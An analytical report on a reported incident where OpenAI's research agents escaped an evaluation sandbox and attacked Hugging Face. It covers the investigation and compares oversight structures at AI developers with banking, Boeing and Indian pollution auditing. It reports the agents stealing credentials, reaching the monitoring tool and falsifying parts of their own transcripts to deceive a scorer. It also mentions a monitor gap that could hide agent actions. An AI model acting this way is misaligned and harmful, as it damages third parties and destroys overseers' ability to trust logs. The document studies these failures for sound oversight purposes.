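OpenAI's new response rules cover both detecting a problem and deciding what to do about it. As of 26 August, OpenAI aimed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

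The new rule reverses the burden of proof. In June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule it would have had to pause because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, whether or not they foresaw an attack on Hugging Face.

If nobody answers the page, the rule has no effect yet and the evaluation keeps running. OpenAI said it was working on infrastructure to end an evaluation automatically when staff do not respond "within a short period of time", but did not say how long. Because the agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool, the automatic shutdown also needs to be inaccessible to them.

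The two half-hours add up to an hour if everything goes to plan. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from its servers, so a response an hour after that extraction would have been too late to prevent the theft. The agents took nearly 13 hours to get from running commands on one machine to administrative control across several groups of machines, and a one-hour response could have prevented much of that. Whether an hour is fast enough therefore depends on how early the monitor raises the alert.

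The rule could interrupt research often because it requires teams to dismiss alerts "conclusively." If the monitor raises 40 severe alerts a month and the teams can dismiss three-quarters of them in time, ten experiments will have to pause each month. Researchers who lose days of work will want a less sensitive monitor, and some of their complaints will be justified. The people whose experiments are interrupted should therefore not set the monitor's threshold.

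OpenAI also plans to define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who decides on pausing, containment, telling outsiders and restarting. Deciding to restart needs as much care as deciding to stop. On 7 July the company resumed evaluations after repairing the flaw it had found, although its incident leaders did not understand what the agents had been using the service for. A sensible condition for restarting would be that someone can explain both the technical fault and the agents' behaviour.

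### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The METR and Redwood investigators made three two-day visits to OpenAI. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions concerned the agents and the evaluation. Safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned changes were out of scope. The investigators therefore did not examine the warning in May, the decision in June or the claim about the monitor. As a result, the account of who knew what at OpenAI relies almost entirely on the company's own statements.

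Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". A regulator might not have been able to fill the gap, because the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to models that have been put on the market, and OpenAI's research model never had been, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out.

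The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text. Wijk and colleagues said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting, although they stood by their conclusions.

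Their largest practical problem was the amount of text. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about 70,000 messages and files from the board. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one. Reading them all would take 65,000 hours, and three people working ten hours a day for six days have only 180.

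They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The research model was behind the rest. The people came from other institutions, but using another call to a model under investigation is the lowest degree of separation.

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check. One overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent description, the AI reader failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them.

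They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but also said they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Both statements are probably right, though nobody checked them by having people read the same transcripts. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET similarly said that security logs held too much information "for any one human to handle" and suggested having language models read them continuously.

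### Missing and falsified records

The investigators' most valuable contribution may have been to question whether they had the right transcripts, since further analysis of the ones they had would not have revealed what was missing. On the second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and had AI agents look for the transcripts the messages came from. They could find the author of only three of the 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, and 99 of a new sample of 100 messages could be traced to an identifiable agent.

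The fuller set also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. They thought the true share was somewhat higher, because their search had missed some cases they already knew about. All the falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

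The agents falsified transcripts to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would check them for signs of cheating, but OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The investigators found no case where an agent's stated reason for falsifying a transcript was to deceive people, but the transcripts could still have misled anyone who relied on them.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may be compatible, because a log can accurately record the output an agent received even if a different command produced it. But the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publishing their own, and neither report establishes whether the accounts are compatible. A reviewer would be safer comparing the transcript with a second record, made by a part of the system that the agents cannot reach.

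Checking a random sample of the AI readers' work is much harder here than for single commands. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the transcripts marked as clean contain a falsification, people would have to read about 60 of them and find no falsifications, which would take 3,000 hours at 50 hours per transcript. As with planted dangerous requests, it would take less time to insert known falsifications into copies of the transcripts and count how many the AI readers find. The investigators could run the same test on another developer's model, which had no part in the incident, and see whether it finds what GPT-5.6 Sol misses.

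## How far one firm can separate its own overseers

The on-call staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue in June worked for the same company as the researchers running it, and so did the leaders who never heard about the agents' message board. OpenAI has since changed who must respond to an alert and how quickly. A company can also change whom its reviewers report to. Banks have worked on how to structure these reporting lines for more than twenty years, and much of the advice to AI developers draws on their experience.

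### Three lines in one company

In the three lines model that banks mostly use, the people who make and sell the products are the first line, risk and compliance staff are the second, and internal audit is the third. The first line also manages the risks of its own work, and the second both helps and challenges the first.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the model to AI developers. In his version, research and product managers are responsible for the risks of their own projects, and a chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and to a risk committee of the board. All of them belong to management, whereas the internal auditors answer to the board. In a typical company, the arrangement looks like this:

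| | Product or research lead | Head of risk or safety | Head of internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | Senior executives | Usually the chief executive | The board, often through its audit committee |
| Who sets their pay | Senior executives | Usually the chief executive | The board, often with advice from executives |
| Who informs them | Their own staff | Mostly the teams they check | Anyone in the firm, since they can demand records and interviews |
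| Who can dismiss them | Senior executives | The chief executive, at some banks only with the board's consent | The board |

The head of risk has the most awkward position, because opposing a launch means arguing with a colleague in front of the person who sets both their bonuses. In a study of past failures in banking, cited by Schuett, Arndorfer and Minto found that risk staff were often too close to the people making the profits and lacked the expertise to challenge them. Risk staff may also not realise that they see only what the product teams choose to show them.

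The model is very popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% among financial institutions. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. He counts its failure to prevent past scandals and crises as only weak evidence against it, because the firms involved may have implemented it badly.

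The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the survey didn't measure the risk itself, and managers who have just passed an audit may feel safer even if the risk hasn't fallen. Other studies have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Fraud usually leaves financial records that auditors know how to read, whereas a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is less likely to leave evidence they can interpret.

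### What internal auditors could do at an AI developer

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) starts with the directors, most of whom work part-time and depend on executives for information. The executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that account. For example, if the risk officer reports that a model passed every safety test, the auditor might add that the training team had adjusted the model after each failure and repeated the same tests.

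Schuett suggests that the auditors could ask how the company decides which dangerous capabilities to test for and which to leave out. They could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge interpretations that seem too convenient. They could also check whether staff follow the purpose of the company's safety policy or only its wording. A pause is so expensive that the people who decide whether the safeguards are adequate have a strong incentive to say they are.

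This kind of work might have helped OpenAI before July. An auditor does not respond to live alerts, but could have sent a realistic practice alert through the system in the spring and followed it from person to person. If it had stopped with staff who had no rule for when to end an evaluation, the board could have learned about the gap before the attack on another company.

Internal audit could also receive reports from employees who are afraid to complain to their managers. In Schuett's example, an engineer sees a model show early signs of seeking power, but the research lead threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. Because the auditors are employees too, the engineer can show them confidential material without sending it outside the firm. The auditors can then take the case to the directors.

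Schuett concedes three limits, the first of which is that auditors could delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in the methods, which could have added weeks or months. He argues that the delay could also have helped the developer, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That is not the best example, because an auditor of risk management would be unlikely to check the facts in a demonstration. The stronger argument is that a few weeks' delay does little harm compared with a serious accident, if auditors make one less likely.

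He also accepts that senior managers can capture the auditors informally, whatever the formal structure. Drawing on research into audits of computer systems, he says in one of his recommendations that auditors need the support of senior management and quick answers from the teams they examine. This dependence makes informal capture hard to avoid. A chief executive who can't fire the head of audit can still withhold support, for example by letting requests for data wait for a month.

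The last limit is that the benefits depend on able people, and few know both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing, and notes that AI tools could help. However, if auditors use the company's own model, the function meant to be the most separate will rely on the least separate form of oversight.

Schuett's advice about coordination is harder to accept in full. He wants internal and external reviewers to use the same terms, threat models and thresholds, and to combine their reports where appropriate, because directors who receive many disconnected reports can miss gaps between them. But reviewers who share a threat model will also share its omissions, so their errors will be more correlated. A board could ask its reviewers to agree on terms but list dangers separately.

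### Who can stop a release

One of OpenAI's two main internal bodies, the Safety Advisory Group, consists of company leaders from different departments. It oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. The group reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision, so the group cannot block approval. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that leadership can also decide without the group's participation.

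The Safety and Security Committee has more power. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they secured a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if it met the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair could attend the company's board meetings but not be a member of that board.

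Even so, this committee is only partly separate from the company. At the time of the restructuring, most of the Foundation's directors, including the chief executive, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation owned about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. A delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion on paper.

It is also unclear how often either body takes part. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its decisions on whether a model's protections are adequate "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves open which decisions reach them. A company could reasonably leave its directors out of minor decisions, but it would be more reassuring if OpenAI named the decisions that cannot go ahead without them.

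OpenAI has used the advisory group's judgment to defend itself in public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported an accusation that the company had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it and cited the group's view that the release complied with the company's framework. The group may well have been right, but it was made up of the company's own leaders, and outsiders had little way to test its opinion.

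The group also depends on other staff for its evidence. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI disputed a Financial Times story saying it had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI said the team remained. Whichever account is right, a company can weaken an oversight committee by reassigning the people who prepare its papers, even if the committee's powers stay the same.

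Anthropic gives more formal power to one person. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive both approve relevant decisions to train or deploy a model. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer belongs to the first line or the second. The distinction matters because someone who shares a decision cannot also challenge it independently. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He can presumably refuse a release without fearing for his career, but he also owns part of the company and leads much of the research he has to judge.

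The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent. Under the same policy, Anthropic consults the trust on policy changes and, before deploying a model, gives it the safety reports behind the decision. The trustees cannot veto a single release, but they can replace most of the directors, so they are quite independent of the managers. Their independence from the owners is conditional, though. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

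Anthropic also has a team whose job is to show how its alignment methods could fail. In October 2025 the company published the team's review of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, along with a separate review by METR. Like the opposed advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the reviewers succeed by finding weaknesses. The team can't hold a model back, but its criticism is harder for managers to ignore when it is published.

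Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. The February 2025 version of its safety framework named three, two at DeepMind and one at Google, as examples of bodies that would approve its response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led one of the DeepMind councils, and the chief operating officer has co-chaired the other. Stelling and colleagues, who scored a later version, found that it refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" but does not clearly state whether these advise or oversee.

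| Body | Who sits on it | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Recommends |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the Foundation | Can halt a release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | A senior executive | Approves together with the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees without a stake | Receives reports and can replace most directors |
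| Anthropic's stress-testing team | Researchers | Criticises the evidence |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Senior staff | Approve responses to dangerous capabilities, on paper |

### Twelve safety frameworks compared

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They scored each framework on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with 0% for no mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%.

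Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft had the best score, 50%, because its framework places AI risk under the company's general governance, which includes independent internal audit. But it was unclear whether Microsoft's auditors would judge the risks or only check that staff had followed the procedure.

A zero means that a company's safety framework did not commit to having internal auditors examine catastrophic AI risk. The company may still have auditors. Meta and Amazon are among the seven that scored zero, and Schuett noted in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have an internal audit function. Such companies could probably make the commitment quite quickly because they already have staff who report to the board, although those staff would have to learn about AI.

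Stelling and colleagues generously counted three companies as having oversight by a board-level risk committee. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, but Anthropic scored 25% because its board approves the policy and receives the reports but has no designated risk committee. Only G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, clearly had a management committee devoted to AI risk.

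Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. G42 then came third overall and second on governance. The researchers published their reasoning for each score, and the scores may be fair, but here too an organisation was marking work it had contributed to.

The more basic limitation is that Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised, so a company could score well by writing a good framework and ignoring it, or score badly despite having good auditors because its framework was vague. The results are most useful for showing what developers could promise using provisions that already exist. On governance, a company that adopted the best provisions from across the twelve frameworks would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. This gap was wider than on any other part of the assessment, perhaps because companies can copy reporting lines from banks,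 while no one yet has a reliable way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system.

Some of the scores are for documents that have since changed. Stelling and colleagues revised their text in 2026 but still scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as its main policy. By August it was preparing a new version of that policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

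The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than most of the frameworks did. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done, agree to allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks. A supervisory body oversees how the company manages them. Managers own the risks their work creates. A senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors those managers, and must not also run research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the supervisory body assurance that the system works, with the help of an internal audit function "or equivalent".

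This is effectively the three lines model, though the code does not use that name. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The rule that the monitoring executive cannot run research is particularly useful because it prevents a co-founder who leads research from filling that role. But the phrase "or equivalent" lets a company call an existing committee its audit function, and the code does not specify who may dismiss the head of risk or the head of audit.

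### Boeing's authorised employees

Aviation is a difficult test of internal oversight because the overseers had legal authority. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorised about 1,500 Boeing employees to certify some of the company's work on its behalf. Fewer than 50 FAA staff supervised them. Boeing hired, paid and managed these employees. Since 2009 it had also selected them for this role, which the FAA had previously done.

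In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. In both cases, one faulty sensor led a flight-control program to push the nose down repeatedly. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the program was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had several times failed to pass important information on to the agency.

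In a survey Boeing carried out in 2016, before the crashes, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey cannot show whether the pressure changed any particular decision. But when this many overseers fear the consequences of complaining, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an aircraft is safe.

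Congress passed a law in 2020 that gave the FAA a say in each new appointment and prohibited interference. Boeing also reorganised the unit so that ordinary project managers had less control over it. In February 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA reported that the new structure reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still punish authorised employees through their salaries and layoff rankings.

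The most informative finding for an AI developer is that Boeing's old managers kept some influence over the overseers through pay and job security, even though Boeing had changed the reporting line, a regulator approved the appointments, and the law supported the overseers. Safety staff at an AI developer usually have no regulator to support them. However, the comparison does not prove that internal overseers are worthless, because the FAA could not have done the same work with its own staff, and the regulator also had failures in the 737 MAX program.

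### Auditors who share a firm with consultants

Britain went further in accounting. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit most of the country's largest companies, and they also sell tax advice and consulting. Critics argued that auditors would hesitate to offend companies that might buy other services. The construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, months after its auditor approved its accounts. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, later asked the four firms to separate their audit practices operationally by June 2024.

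Under this arrangement, each audit practice has its own board with a majority of independent members, and the firm publishes separate financial results for it. The firm must pay audit partners mainly for the quality of their audits and cannot persistently subsidise the practice from its other business. The auditors and consultants still belong to one firm, with one name and one senior partner.

In the regulator's inspections of the largest firms, the share of audits that needed no more than limited improvements rose from 71% in 2020–21 to 77% in 2022–23. However, those figures include smaller firms that did not have to separate anything, the inspectors chose different audits each year, and the firms were investing in quality under the threat of large fines. The rise is consistent with separation helping, but it would be unwise to credit separation with much of it.

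EY planned to split its auditors and consultants into two separate businesses worldwide, but abandoned the plan in April 2023 after its American leaders objected. A main point of dispute was how many tax specialists the audit business should keep, since auditors need them to check complicated accounts. An AI developer would have a similar problem, because auditors who cannot call on the company's best researchers may be independent but unable to understand what they are checking.

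The accounting firms also have an easier task in one respect, because their auditors examine other companies and the separation is meant to stop the rest of the firm from influencing them. An AI developer's auditors examine their own employer, and even a perfect barrier between departments would not change that.

### What protection from dismissal can achieve

The obvious lesson from Boeing is to protect overseers' jobs and pay. Suppose a head of safety testing is deciding whether to oppose a launch. There is a 20% chance that the chief executive would respond by dismissing them, which would cost them $500,000, so the expected loss is $100,000. They would also lose a $30,000 bonus. They own shares worth $3 million, and the delay would lower the price by 4%, or $120,000. The company can reduce these costs step by step:

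| Arrangement | Expected loss from dismissal | Lost bonus | Loss on shares | Total cost of objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | $100,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $250,000 |
| Only the board can dismiss them, and the chance falls to 4% | $20,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| The board also sets the bonus, whatever happens to the launch | $20,000 | $0 | $120,000 | $140,000 |
| They also hold cash instead of shares | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |

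With these numbers, protection from dismissal removes about a third of the cost of objecting, and the shares matter more than the job. The shares will often matter more at companies whose value has risen very fast. Moving a safety tester to a new reporting line does little about shares they received years ago. The company would have to buy those shares or let the tester sell them, and then pay enough cash to keep someone whom competitors would offer equity.

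Strong protection also makes a bad overseer hard to remove. A head of audit who blocks everything, or who stops paying attention, may be almost as harmful as a captured one. A fixed, non-renewable term would help with both problems, because the head of audit could not win reappointment by pleasing the company, and a bad one would leave when the term ended. The board could still dismiss the head of audit earlier for a stated reason, such as dishonesty, after hearing their reply.

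Employees further down also need protection. Anthropic scored 90% for this in Stelling and colleagues' comparison. Under version 2.2 of its policy, staff could anonymously report a breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also committed to prohibiting retaliation and to providing a way for complaints about that officer's conduct to reach a director. It promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Such channels are cheap and could be very valuable, but only if staff notice a problem and believe the company's promises.

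Some influences reach everyone in a company, however well it protects its overseers. The chief executive sets the strategy and has much influence over who joins and stays. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive also sits on the board that is supposed to supervise management. A board may be unable to use its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors discovered in November 2023.

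A company's overseers also all depend on its income. If customers leave for a competitor after a long delay, the company may have to cut the safety team's budget along with everyone else's. The board can approve the auditors' budget and computing power for several years at a time, which prevents managers from cutting them in retaliation, but it cannot guarantee money that the company no longer has. The directors may also sincerely want the launch to succeed, for example because they believe a less careful rival will otherwise get ahead.

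Shared information may be the hardest problem to solve from inside. Suppose that 15% of serious faults never appear in the records that internal reviewers use. The safety team and the auditors each miss 10% of the faults that do appear, and their errors are independent. Together they miss

15% + 85% × 10% × 10% ≈ 15.9%

of all faults. Adding another reviewer who is just as good and just as independent lowers this only to about 15.1%. No amount of job protection changes the 15%, because brave and well-paid reviewers still cannot report what they have no way to see. If the auditors can collect raw logs themselves and the share of unrecorded faults falls to 5%, the original two reviewers miss about 6%.

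Internal auditors could routinely compare one set of records with another, as the METR and Redwood investigators did at OpenAI. They have an advantage over outside investigators because they can learn which records exist, but they need the right to look at those records without asking the team they are checking.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and how the company develops its models. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta blamed a culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety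 and accountability", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

OpenAI disputes the state's framing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. On the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced a pilot that brings in staff from outside organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

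The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quoted Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) pointed out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been harmless. A company that looks harder for such cases will find more of them, so the count alone does not show that OpenAI is worse than its competitors.

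The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It wants the court to order changes, make the company give up profits from any misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations very differently, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

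The two defendants are the company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the Safety and Security Committee. The state refers to them together as "OpenAI", but lawyers often group defendants for convenience, so the shared name is not a finding that the Foundation failed to act independently. To decide whether the internal overseers failed, someone would have to establish what the advisory group and the committee knew about the warnings in May and June, whether they asked for more, and whether managers followed their advice.

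The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, company blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has shared information and will continue to. An internal auditor at OpenAI could have read the originals without a subpoena, but would have needed the company's permission to publish them. The attorney general can ask a judge to compel disclosure, but first has to learn which records to ask for.

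## What overseers from other institutions add

Outside overseers often share the attorney general's problem. They can object without an employer's permission, but they may not know what there is to object to. Insiders usually know more and have more to lose. The chance that a reviewer brings a fault to light depends on both:

P(reviewer reports a fault) = P(reviewer sees it) × P(reviewer reports it after seeing it)

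Suppose an internal tester sees 85% of serious faults and reports half of them, while an outside evaluator with a summary and a few weeks' use of the model sees 30% and reports 95% of them. The tester then reports about 43% of all serious faults and the evaluator about 29%. If the evaluator gets a desk inside the company and sees 70% of the faults, the evaluator's share rises to about 67%.

But the company usually decides whom to invite and what to show them. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a report without quite noticing. If that cuts the share of discovered faults that the embedded evaluator reports from 95% to 60%, the evaluator reports 42% of all faults, slightly less than the internal tester does.

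### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system whose written rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who cheated.

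The plant still chose and paid the auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At prices that low, some auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four changes:

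- The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

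Near the end of the second year, engineers also re-checked some plants under the old system, without using the results to judge the auditors. The comparison was striking:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely put within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne-particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

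"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. This is a convenient range for an invented reading because it shows compliance without being suspiciously low. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, with the same staff and equipment, and reported more honestly under the new one. Better auditors therefore can't explain the result. The systems differed in who chose the firms, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

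About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and a few extreme readings account for part of it. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The way the regulator penalised violations probably explains this pattern. Honest reports changed the behaviour of plants that risked severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

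### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but this comparison was not randomised. The researchers think some of the changes would fail on their own. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, however often someone re-checks the work. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

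The warning about choice and payment is the lesson that applies best to AI developers. Gujarat already had rotation, certification and severe penalties for cheating, yet nearly three readings in ten were false. An AI developer that chooses its own assessor and can decline to renew the arrangement has much the same power over that assessor as the plants had over theirs, even if no money changes hands.

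Accuracy bonuses are harder to copy in AI oversight. Two engineers who sample water from the same pipe should get similar measurements, but two competent teams can reasonably disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. If a fund paid the first team for agreeing with the second, both would have a reason to give the conventional answer, and their errors would become more correlated.

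Random re-checks also work better on many small measurements than on a few large judgments. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and engineers independently re-check each with 20% probability, they have an 89% chance of re-checking at least one. If an AI assessment has two main conclusions, both wrong, the same re-check rate gives a 36% chance, so a second team would do better to repeat the whole analysis behind each major conclusion.

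Auditors in Gujarat had another advantage: they could directly sample what came out of a pipe. An assessor at an AI company has to learn which models, training runs and logs exist, and depends on the company to reveal them. Incentives to report honestly don't give assessors that knowledge, which is why AI evaluators have asked for positions inside the companies.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

Outside testing of AI models began well before anyone proposed such places. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. In most of this work, the evaluators questioned a model but knew little about the company that developed it.

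METR and Redwood Research tried a closer arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, starting the day after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI laptops never left the building.

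Their task was to find gaps in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new ones, including one that could have hidden many of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has since fixed every gap that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published a summary in October. The results describe the monitoring system as of 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

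METR had carried out a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March, and also found new weaknesses. At each company, one or two visitors took less than a month to find faults that capable security staff had missed. This is good evidence that outsiders can add something, though it doesn't show how many faults remained undiscovered.

Reviewers can estimate the remainder if they search separately. Suppose one finds six weaknesses, the other finds five, and three are on both lists. If their searches are independent, the second reviewer's five are a fair sample of all the weaknesses, and the first reviewer caught three-fifths of that sample. The total is then about

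6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10

Together they have found eight faults, so an estimated two or so remain. The estimate is too low if both tend to look in the same places, because the overlap then makes their searches seem more complete than they are. Numbers this small make it rough, but a board would still learn more from it than from a list of faults alone.

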